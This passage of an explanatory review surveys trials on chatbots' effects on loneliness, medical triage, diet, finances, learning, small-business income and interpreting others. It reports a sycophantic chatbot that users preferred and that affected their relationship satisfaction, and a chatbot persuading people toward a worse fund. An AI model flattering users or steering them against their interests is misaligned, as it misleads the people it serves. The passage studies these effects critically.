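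People in both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so they seem to have judged their social lives differently rather than withdrawn from them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their relationships. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the study didn't randomize how understood people felt, and someone who had quarrelled with her friends that week might report feeling both misunderstood and dissatisfied. An extra study of single conversations found no sign that the sycophantic chatbot made people blame the other person more.

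Both groups in this comparison talked to a chatbot, as in the British advice trial, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of chatting itself. They spent similar amounts of time with other people, but this doesn't show that using a chatbot leaves social contact unchanged. Data from the group without a chatbot help little with that question, because its members answered only the first and last surveys.

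Immediately after their sessions, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the other versions, felt better and intended more strongly to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks.

Many users would also choose the sycophantic version. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, so the result reflects first impressions. Still, this preference is a problem for the proposal to let users choose between a concierge, a collaborator and a coach, since many might choose whichever agrees with them.

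### Taking AI away from people who already use it

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones.

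About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether using AI for everyday tasks affects people's social lives, even if they don't use it for company.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the benefit may have been tiny. The 14-day group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent in-person interactions (0.18). In daily surveys, they reported more social interactions, and this difference grew over the two weeks. The difference in time spent socialising also grew, but it wasn't detectable on average. Mood and broader well-being showed no detectable change, so a study measuring only those would have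 missed the social effects.

Loneliness was a primary outcome with its own preregistered hypothesis, so this result is stronger evidence than Ibrahim and colleagues' exploratory result on satisfaction. The result is still borderline, because mood also had its own hypothesis and a simple correction for testing both would raise the p-value for loneliness to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues also departed from their plan by using all the survey waves instead of only the first and last, though an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

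#### What the one-day group does

A comparison group that carried on using AI as usual would have had a very different experience of the study. By asking its members to stop for a day, the researchers gave everyone the same basic experience of accepting money to give up AI and then going without it. People in both groups had some reason to think about their AI use and to expect a change. The drawback is that the comparison group also got a little of the treatment:

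measured difference = effect of 14 days without AI − effect of one day without AI.

If a single day without AI does little, the measured difference is close to the full effect of two weeks.

Comparing against a one-day group doesn't remove every bias. People who stopped using AI for 14 days knew they were making the bigger change, and they reported their own loneliness and social contact. More of them also completed the final survey, 86% compared with 74% of the one-day group. They could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group could earn only $5.71. The study understates the benefit of stopping if the people who left the one-day group were becoming lonelier, and overstates it if they were doing well. Adjusting for the kinds of people who dropped out gave similar results, but it couldn't account for reasons the researchers hadn't measured. About 19% of those who finished in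 the 14-day group also used AI at least once when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

#### Whether the difference lasted

Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely (interval roughly −0.30 to −0.03). Its members also reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But in ChatGPT usage records from the 326 people who shared them, the groups did not differ detectably in messages or time. The records may have come from too few people to reveal a difference. Or people who had given up AI for two weeks may have overstated how much they had cut down, in which case they might also have understated their loneliness.

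Zhao and colleagues think that AI assistants displace small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, participants mentioned in 7.7% of answers that they had turned to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI. They reported better social interactions in about 42% of answers, little or no change in about another 42%, and worse or mixed interactions in 9%. A simpler explanation is that spending two weeks without a familiar tool, while regularly answering questions about their social lives, prompted some people to make more of an effort with others.

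#### Why stopping isn't the reverse of starting

A trial that gives people a chatbot estimates the effect of starting to use one, while the deactivation experiment estimates the effect of a short break on people who already rely on AI. These effects don't have to be equal and opposite. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for two years may have stopped ringing her mother about them, so taking ChatGPT away might prompt her to ring again. Someone who started last week probably still rings her mother. In line with this, stopping reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts.

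This could also explain why Sam didn't make the UBC students lonelier, since a few messages a day to a new chatbot needn't replace much else. Years of taking everyday questions to a chatbot might still slowly reduce people's contact with others, so the results could be compatible. But this explanation needs testing, because the studies also differ in their participants, the kind of chatbot and the comparison group.

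The experiment doesn't show whether people would be better off without AI altogether. Every participant was willing to give it up for $40 a week, which excludes people who need it more. The two groups worked about the same number of hours, but they may have differed in how much they got done. Two weeks without AI may also feel like a welcome break in a way that a year would not.

### Why heavy users can be lonelier without AI being the cause

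People who use chatbots a lot tend to report worse social lives. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The link between chatbot use and depression in young adults may also reflect this kind of *reverse causation*.

Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than light users even if chatting has no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may chat more. Suppose a study follows 100 people, 50 of whom are lonely at the start. Thirty of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10 of the others, and nobody's loneliness changes. At the end, 75% of heavy users (30 of 40) are lonely, compared with 33% of light users (20 of 60).

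Researchers can partly fix this by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start. But if someone's partner leaves her in the second week, she may become lonelier and turn to a chatbot that same evening. She completed the first questionnaire before the breakup, so researchers may still attribute her increased loneliness to the chatbot.

This problem affected the interpretation of a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025. Its 981 participants used a now-outdated version of ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked.

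The updated report of the trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who voluntarily used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. Early accounts had described some differences between conditions. For instance, an MIT Media Lab summary reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use.

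Researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions but let them choose how long to chat. Longer use could therefore be linked to worse outcomes because people who were doing worse chatted more, or because long conversations did similar harm in every condition. The MIT Media Lab itself describes the link as a correlation that doesn't establish causation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatting was better or worse than not chatting. To find out whether longer use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

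Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer but did not randomly assign them to groups. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots that play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey. Those who used them more at the second survey also spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being.

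Zhang and colleagues suggest that sustained use may lower well-being by leaving less time for other people. But the second survey measured later use, in-person contact and later well-being at the same time, so the order could be different. Someone who became depressed during the year might see fewer friends and then spend more time with chatbots. After accounting for early well-being and later use, the analysis detected no direct link between early use and later well-being.

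The proposed link between use and well-being through in-person contact is also weak. Use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and one standard deviation less contact was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

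Dropout adds uncertainty, since 63% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey. Most dropped out because they left Prolific, the site used to recruit them. But people with higher well-being and people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but the people who dropped out may have differed in other ways.

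More frequent surveys can show which change tends to come first. According to 404 Media, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 people by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn found that turning to chatbots for companionship predicted later loneliness, and that loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship. Folk suggested that chatbots could be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company. He cautioned, however, against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives might drive both loneliness and chatbot use.

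The deactivation experiment provides a further check because it assigned people at random to stop using AI. If more time with AI each day makes people lonelier, heavier users should benefit more from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect on loneliness was almost the same regardless of how much daily use people had reported beforehand. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, and nearly everyone in the experiment used AI mainly for practical tasks. A similar experiment with heavy users of companion chatbots would better test whether using those chatbots makes them lonelier.

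## Health decisions, diet, money, study and income

Researchers can measure loneliness and mood only by asking people how they feel. They can check other outcomes against records such as a doctor's diagnosis, a food diary, an exam paper or a shop's accounts. This lets them compare how well a model performs alone with how well people do when they use it, and the gap can be very large.

### Medical decisions

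Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this gap in an Oxford trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

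The 1,298 British participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a comparison group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but was better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of somewhat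 under half.

#### Where the information was lost

In the chat transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Out of 100 cases, a model working alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. It mentioned one to its user in about 69, and the user's final answer included one in at most 34. Roughly 26 of those 95 right answers therefore never came up in the chat, and about 35 more came up but didn't make it into the final answer.

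The first loss happened partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, 16 of which began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

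The second loss happened because users couldn't tell which suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users did only slightly better than chance. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

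If users can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, the favourable opinions in Yam's survey are weak evidence that chatbots improve health decisions.

#### Tests without patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether testing the models without users would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions in the style of a medical licensing exam, covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

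They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also had difficulty with different scenarios than real people, so the simulation couldn't show where the problems were. The same weakness could affect any method that uses simulated users to judge advice, including the hindsight training in *RLHS*.

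The trial's models date from 2024 and could already name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so the greater medical knowledge of newer models could add little on that measure. A newer model would help more by prompting users for missing symptoms and making clear which explanation is most likely. Nobody in the trial was ill, and real pain or fear might make people describe their symptoms more or less carefully. A right decision is only a proxy for better health, though a fairly good one when the wrong decision would be to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage.

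### Diet and exercise

*When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that used people's food diaries rather than relying on their memory of what they ate. In the seven-week randomised trial, which 81 of 87 participants completed, everyone logged their meals in MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, and a chatbot sent them summaries and charts of what they had eaten.

One group got a basic version that filled in fixed templates. Another group got templates that a small language model, Llama 3 8B, had reworded to sound more natural. The last group got the reworded messages and counselling from a version of that model trained on expert-checked replies to problems such as stress eating.

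The researchers measured how far people's intake was from the goals the app had set for them. If the goal is 2,000 calories, someone who eats 1,600 or 2,400 is 20% off. Between the first and last weeks, the average distance from the calorie goal fell from 26.7% to 23.4% in the counselling group, from 25.4% to 24.3% in the rewording group and from 22.0% to 21.3% in the basic group. The counselling group improved most, but it started furthest from the goal, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

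The trial compared three pairs of groups on calories and five nutrients, 18 comparisons in all. One was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The groups didn't differ detectably in mood either.

In a separate test, 20 raters preferred the reworded version of a message 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time, which suggested a better result than the study found. The participants were less impressed. Some liked the counsellor's supportive tone, but others found its advice generic or even counterproductive. More than 39% of participants praised the charts, which every group had and which didn't need a language model.

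With about 27 people per group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.75 or more, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the summaries themselves improved anyone's diet. The counselling model was small by current standards and didn't use the food diary when it gave advice. Food diaries are also self-reported, and people may leave out snacks they are embarrassed about.

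#### A friendlier coach

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether empathy makes an exercise coach more effective. The team built three WhatsApp chatbots on GPT-4o. One had instructions not to show empathy, one responded as the model normally does, and one followed a method based on how health professionals respond to patients. Each participant used all three in turn, a week at a time, over six weeks.

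There was no statistically significant difference between the most empathetic version of the coach and the one without empathy in either usefulness ratings or changes in step counts, so the results don't establish that people preferred a less effective coach. The version without empathy had the highest average usefulness rating, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.87 for the most empathetic one. Average daily steps rose by 99 over a week with the most empathetic version and fell by 96 over a week with the unempathetic one, but the margins of error on these changes were more than 800 steps either way.

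The study started with 33 people, but the analysis covers only 13, mainly because 16 dropped out before they had tried all three versions. Participants also reported their own step counts. Steps rose over the six weeks by about 69 for each day in the study, but there was no comparison group, so the cause could have been the coaching, the reminders, the weather or the departure of less motivated people. Li, Liang and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older, scripted chatbots raised daily steps by 735 on average. A larger trial with pedometers could show whether newer chatbots raise step counts by more.

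### Simulating a lifetime of financial advice

It would take 43 years to find out whether advice to a 22-year-old leaves her better off at 65. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated those years instead. Their method has five steps:

1. About 1,000 American adults write messages to a chatbot, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest.
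2. A simulated person starts work at 22 with no savings. The program randomly picks the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and job status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replies with advice.
4. A second model turns the advice into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four kinds of investment.
5. The program randomly draws the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns, updates the person's savings and goes back to step 2 for the next year.

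In one example, a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 asks for a "somewhat safe way" to start investing. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, saving 15% to 30% of income, and a broad stock-market fund. The second model turns this advice into $22,847 of spending, $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 in stocks. After a year of simulated returns, she has $1,020 in safe assets and $6,247 in stocks, and her pay has risen to $36,528. The program then picks another message, and repeats the process up to age 89 for 1,000 simulated people.

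#### Results

A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Among the simulated people who followed the advice, over 99% owned stocks at some point and almost everyone had a sizeable reserve by age 30. They put nearly all their stock-market money into diversified funds, with only small amounts in individual shares or cryptocurrency. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

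To judge the advice, they compared it with life cycle theory, economists' standard account of how people should spread spending over their lives. In simplified form, a person chooses her spending *c* in each year *t* to maximise

E[Σ βᵗ *u*(*c*ₜ)],

where *u* is the satisfaction she gets from spending and β is the weight she gives to next year compared with this one. A β of 0.96 means that she cares slightly more about the present. GPT-5.2's advice fits a β of 1.044, which would mean caring about 4% more about each year than about the year before it. Few people feel that way, so by this standard the advice makes them save too much and enjoy too little of it in retirement.

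The advice was also poor when people had bad luck. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and spending both fell by about half, even though they had savings for such emergencies. A detailed prompt written by the researchers reduced this problem and brought β down to 0.99. As in the Oxford trial, the model was capable of better results than it gave in response to ordinary users' messages.

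Results also varied with who wrote the messages. Messages from people with low financial literacy led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than messages from people with high literacy. Messages from people who had never asked AI for financial advice led to nearly 6% less wealth than messages from people who had. Women's messages led to about 4% less wealth than men's, mainly because the model recommended fewer stocks.

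To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the gender difference in the recommended share of risky assets came from what men and women wrote, and a third came from the stated gender alone. Holding fewer stocks isn't necessarily a mistake, because it also reduces risk.

#### What simulation can and can't replace

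A simulation can give two groups the same pay rises, job losses and market crashes, so any difference between them must come from the advice. No trial could do this, and the results would take too long to arrive. Because real people wrote the messages, the method also captures some of what users leave out, which Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did not.

But the simulation assumes that people do what the chatbot recommends. It leaves out what happens after the model mentions a right answer, and in the Oxford trial more of the right answers were lost at that stage than before it. The simulation's users also send a single set of messages and can't ask what a term means or object that their rent is too high.

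The comparison with people's current finances also favors the advice. The simulated people have followed it every year since they were 22, and they can't borrow, so none of them has credit-card debt. A 50-year-old respondent with $5,000 in the bank who started following the advice now would have missed 28 years of saving under it. Choukhmane and colleagues leave the question of whether people would follow the advice to future work.

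### How much financial advice people use

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products. Participants then saw an AI-generated recommendation and could change their choices. They earned a small bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

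The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two recommendations, both generated by OpenAI models in 2024. One was aggressive and the other cautious. For example, the aggressive one put 30% into a very high-risk fund and the cautious one put 5% into it. To measure how much of this difference reached people's final portfolios, the researchers gave each portfolio *p* a position between the two recommendations:

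*a*(*p*) = (*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ) · (*p* − *r*ᶜ) ÷ ‖*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ‖².

Here *r*ᴬ and *r*ᶜ are the lists of percentages in the aggressive and cautious recommendations. Someone who copies the cautious recommendation scores 0, someone who copies the aggressive one scores 1, and someone halfway between scores 0.5. If everyone ignored the advice, the two groups would have about the same average score. If everyone copied the advice they got, the averages would differ by 1.

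Participants' choices differed by 0.37 (interval 0.30 to 0.43), a little over a third of the difference in the advice they received. About 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

The advice changed how much risk people took, but the two groups' Sharpe ratios didn't differ detectably. The Sharpe ratio is the usual measure of return for risk, and divides a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe product by its risk. However, the recommendations' own ratios were fairly close to begin with. Every participant got advice, so the experiment can't show how much better or worse people would have done without any.

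Participants were poor judges of the advice. Of the 400, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's. Only 3% were right, according to the figures in front of them. Choi and colleagues asked this after people had made their final choice, so some may have been justifying a decision to ignore the advice.

However, following advice more closely isn't always better. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their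 choice. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had less influence.

### Practice scores and exam scores

AI help can improve a student's work while reducing what she learns from it. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues found this in a 2023 trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a maths lesson, students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version, or only their books and notes. They then sat an exam without any help.

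Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison group during practice but 17% lower on the exam. Many had just asked it for answers. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Its users scored 127% higher than the comparison group during practice and about the same on the exam.

Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A company that judged either version by practice scores or students' opinions would have concluded that it improved learning.

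Later studies have found gains as well as losses. In a trial at Harvard published in 2025, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in an active class, where students solve problems together. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. Their impressions matched their results, unlike in the Turkish study. But they took the test right after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered at the end of term.

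World Bank researchers reported another gain in 2025, from an after-school programme in Nigeria. Secondary-school students used Microsoft Copilot for six weeks with guidance from teachers, and then did better than a comparison group on a written test, with an effect size of about 0.3. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some or all of the gain may have come from additional teaching time.

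In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a study for Anthropic with a result closer to the Turkish one. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and randomly decided who could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't detectably faster either. Those in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

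### Advice to business owners

Nicholas Otis and his colleagues ran a five-month trial, first reported in 2023, with 640 small-business owners in Kenya to test whether AI advice raises income. One group could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the other got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profits.

This average combined two opposite results. Among owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial, those with the adviser did about 15% better than those with the guide. Among owners whose businesses had been doing badly, those with the adviser did about 8% worse. Owners in both groups were assigned the adviser or the guide at random, so initial differences in skill or luck can't easily explain these results.

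Both groups of owners used the adviser. An exploratory analysis of their messages suggested that struggling owners asked about harder problems, for which general advice may be less useful. More successful owners may also have been better at spotting which suggestions suited their business. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart, because they didn't control what people asked or which advice they took.

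Rembrand Koning, who worked on the Kenyan trial, and his colleagues later ran an experiment with 515 startups that supports the idea that knowing how to use AI matters. All the firms could use AI, but a randomly chosen group also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around it. That group found 44% more uses for AI and reported about 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. The size of the revenue gain is uncertain because startup revenues vary widely. The founders were also very different from Kenyan shopkeepers, and it isn't clear that the same lessons would help someone whose shop is losing money.

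### What sets the successful trials apart

Comparing these trials can suggest why some found gains and others didn't, but it can't test those explanations, because the trials differ in many ways at once, including subject, length and participants.

Tools may work better when they don't rely on the user for essential facts. The Harvard tutor had step-by-step solutions from the course's teachers, while the models in the Oxford trial received only the details participants thought to mention. But the nutrition chatbot had complete food diaries for its summaries, and neither the rewording nor the counselling produced a consistent improvement.

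Tools may also teach more when they make people do the thinking. The Harvard tutor led students through problems step by step, while the ordinary chatbot in Turkey just gave the answer. But making students think can't be enough by itself, because the tutoring version in Turkey also gave hints, and its users did no better on the exam than students without AI.

The Kenyan results suggest that advice works best for people who can already judge it. If so, chatbots may be least useful to the people who need the most help, such as a patient who can't tell which of two diagnoses is more likely. A tool could help them by recommending one course of action and explaining what would change its recommendation, though the fund experiment shows how much harm this can do when the recommendation is wrong.

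Some of the differences may come from the comparison groups rather than the tools. The Nigerian students' comparison group had no extra lessons, while the Oxford comparison group had search engines.

To test any of these explanations, researchers would need to vary one feature at a time. They could repeat the Oxford trial with two versions of the same model, one that answers immediately and one that first asks about missing symptoms. If people using the second version made better decisions, the improvement could be attributed to the questions, since the model's medical knowledge would be the same in both versions.

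## Checking a user's reading of someone else against that person

An exam paper can show whether a tutor worked, but only a friend can say what she meant by "Fine. Whatever works for you." A chatbot asked to interpret that message has only the text and whatever the user adds, such as that the friend has now cancelled twice. If the user doesn't mention that this friend always writes short messages, the chatbot may well read the short reply as annoyance and confirm what the user already feared.

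This agreement is no evidence that the two of them are right. Let *A* be the user's account, including the message, *C* the chatbot's reading of it, and *T* how annoyed the friend really was. Because the chatbot works only from *A*,

P(*T* | *A*, *C*) = P(*T* | *A*).

Someone who had noticed every clue in the account would learn nothing more about the friend from the chatbot's answer. Real users miss clues, which is the best argument for asking a chatbot, because a model trained on a vast amount of writing may recognise that a phrase is usually harmless. But nobody can tell whether its readings help without hearing from the friend.

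In *ASIDE*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 young adults in romantic relationships. Among those who had used AI after a conflict (apparently 59 people), 56% had used it to work out what the other person was doing or thinking. In separate interviews, one woman complained that her partner's AI had kept making the conflict worse after hearing only his side, though her account is also one-sided.

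Some tools go further and assess the absent partner. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes a system that lets a user upload screenshots of an argument. A language model then fills in a 13-item questionnaire on how each partner handles conflict, and the user can correct the scores. The system labels both partners' styles, for example "avoidant" or "hostile", and simulates the partner so that the user can practise. Three relationship experts tried it with a scene from a reality TV show and found the dialogue realistic. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the simulation resembles real conversations, and suggest asking partners.

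### How psychologists score a reading

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a standard way to measure *empathic accuracy*, which is how well someone infers the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. In a typical version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes, researchers film two people talking in a natural setting such as a waiting room. Straight afterwards, each of them watches the film separately, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches again and guesses what the other was thinking at the other's stopping points. Independent raters compare each guess with what the other person wrote, and give it 0 points if the content is different, 1 if it is similar and 2 if it is essentially the same. The score is

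accuracy = points ÷ (2 × number of guesses).

Someone who gets 7 of the 20 possible points for ten guesses scores 35%. Ickes has put typical scores at about 20% for strangers and up to 35% for close friends and spouses, so even people who know each other well miss most of what the other is thinking.

The procedure needs a film and a laboratory, but its central idea is to collect *paired reports*, in which one person says what she felt and the other says what he thinks she felt, without seeing each other's answers. This is feasible with a fair number of people. *Adult age differences in empathic accuracy* (Blanke et al., 2015) studied 208 women in pairs, some from the same age group and some from different ones.

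Paired reports can also show a couple which differences to discuss. *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026) compared self-reports with partner reports, then interviewed couples about the widest gaps. Asked about one gap, a man said he sometimes lacked the energy to spend time with his partner and wished she would notice. He and his partner were wary of AI tools that interpret emotions, partly because a model might misread them. They preferred a messaging assistant that would detect when a conflict was starting and prompt them both.

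### The truth-and-bias model

In the case of the cancelled dinners, suppose the woman guesses before the chat that her friend's annoyance is 8 out of 10. After the chat, she guesses 9 and feels more certain. A researcher asks the friend separately, and the friend reports 3. The woman's guess was 5 points too high before the chat and 6 points too high after it, though she and the chatbot now agree.

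We can score her confidence too. Suppose she gave her first guess a 60% chance of being within 2 points of the truth, and her guess after the chat an 85% chance. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the guess was within 2 points and 0 if it wasn't. The chat made her guess slightly less accurate and made her much more overconfident. Neither guess was within 2 points, so her penalty rises from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.85² ≈ 0.72.

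One pair can't show whether chatbots generally have this effect. With many pairs, researchers can use the *truth-and-bias model*, which the psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny published in 2011. It explains each judgement *J* by the truth *T*, here the friend's own report, and by a bias variable *B*, something else that might pull the judgement in some direction:

*J* − mean(*T*) = *b*₀ + *t* × (*T* − mean(*T*)) + *b* × (*B* − mean(*B*)) + error.

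In this setting, *B* could be how annoyed the user would have been in her friend's place. The coefficients then have these meanings:

- *b*₀ is how far users overestimate annoyance on average. If it is 1.5, they guess 1.5 points too high.
- *t* is how many points the guess rises when the friend's own report is one point higher. If it is 1, guesses rise and fall in step with the truth. If it is 0, users can't tell annoyed friends from calm ones.
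- *b* is how strongly users judge their friends by themselves. If it is 0.6, a user who would have been one point more annoyed guesses 0.6 points higher, whatever her friend felt.

Suppose the friends in a study report an average annoyance of 4, the users would have averaged 5 in their place, and the coefficients are *b*₀ = 1.5, *t* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6. The woman would have been furious at two cancellations, so her *B* is 9. The model predicts that she will guess

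4 + 1.5 + 0.4 × (3 − 4) + 0.6 × (9 − 5) = 7.5.

Her actual guess of 8 leaves half a point unexplained. The largest single influence, 2.4 points, comes from how she would have felt herself.

To test a chatbot, researchers would randomly assign some users to discuss the message with it and compare the coefficients between groups. Average error alone could mislead them, as an invented example with four friends shows:

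| Friend's own report | Guess before any chat | After chatbot A | After chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Average error | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

Chatbot A tells everyone that their friend is probably less annoyed than they fear. This removes the average overestimate (*b*₀ falls from 2 to 0), but users still can't tell which friend is annoyed (*t* stays at 0). Chatbot B's users still guess 2 points too high, but they can perfectly rank their friends by how annoyed they are (*t* = 1). Both chatbots cut the average error from 2.5 to 2, but only chatbot B helps a user decide which friend to ring first.

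Researchers could also use the chatbot's own reading as a bias variable. A large *b* would then mean that users mostly adopt what the chatbot tells them. That would improve their readings only if the chatbot's readings follow the friends' reports, which researchers could check with the same data.

### Imagining another person's view and asking for it

A chatbot can easily lead the woman through imagining the situation from her friend's perspective. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether doing this helps people read others more accurately. In a preliminary survey of 336 people, 68% predicted that it would. Participants in the experiments tried to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell fake smiles from real ones, spot lies, or predict a partner's preferences, with or without an instruction to adopt the other person's perspective.

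Across all the experiments, people who received the instruction were slightly less accurate than those who didn't, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% interval −0.32 to −0.13). The instruction tended to make people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

Eyal and colleagues explain why earlier research could look more encouraging. Researchers often studied people already known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers. In those cases, anything that stops people from assuming that others think like them will improve their guesses, even if they understand the other person no better, as chatbot A does in the table. When people are alike, the same change can make their guesses worse. In an older study of married couples, the spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own.

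The last of the 25 experiments tested asking the other person as well as imagining their perspective. In 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to translate the answers into ratings.

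| What predictors did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average distance from partner's answer | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 7.05 |
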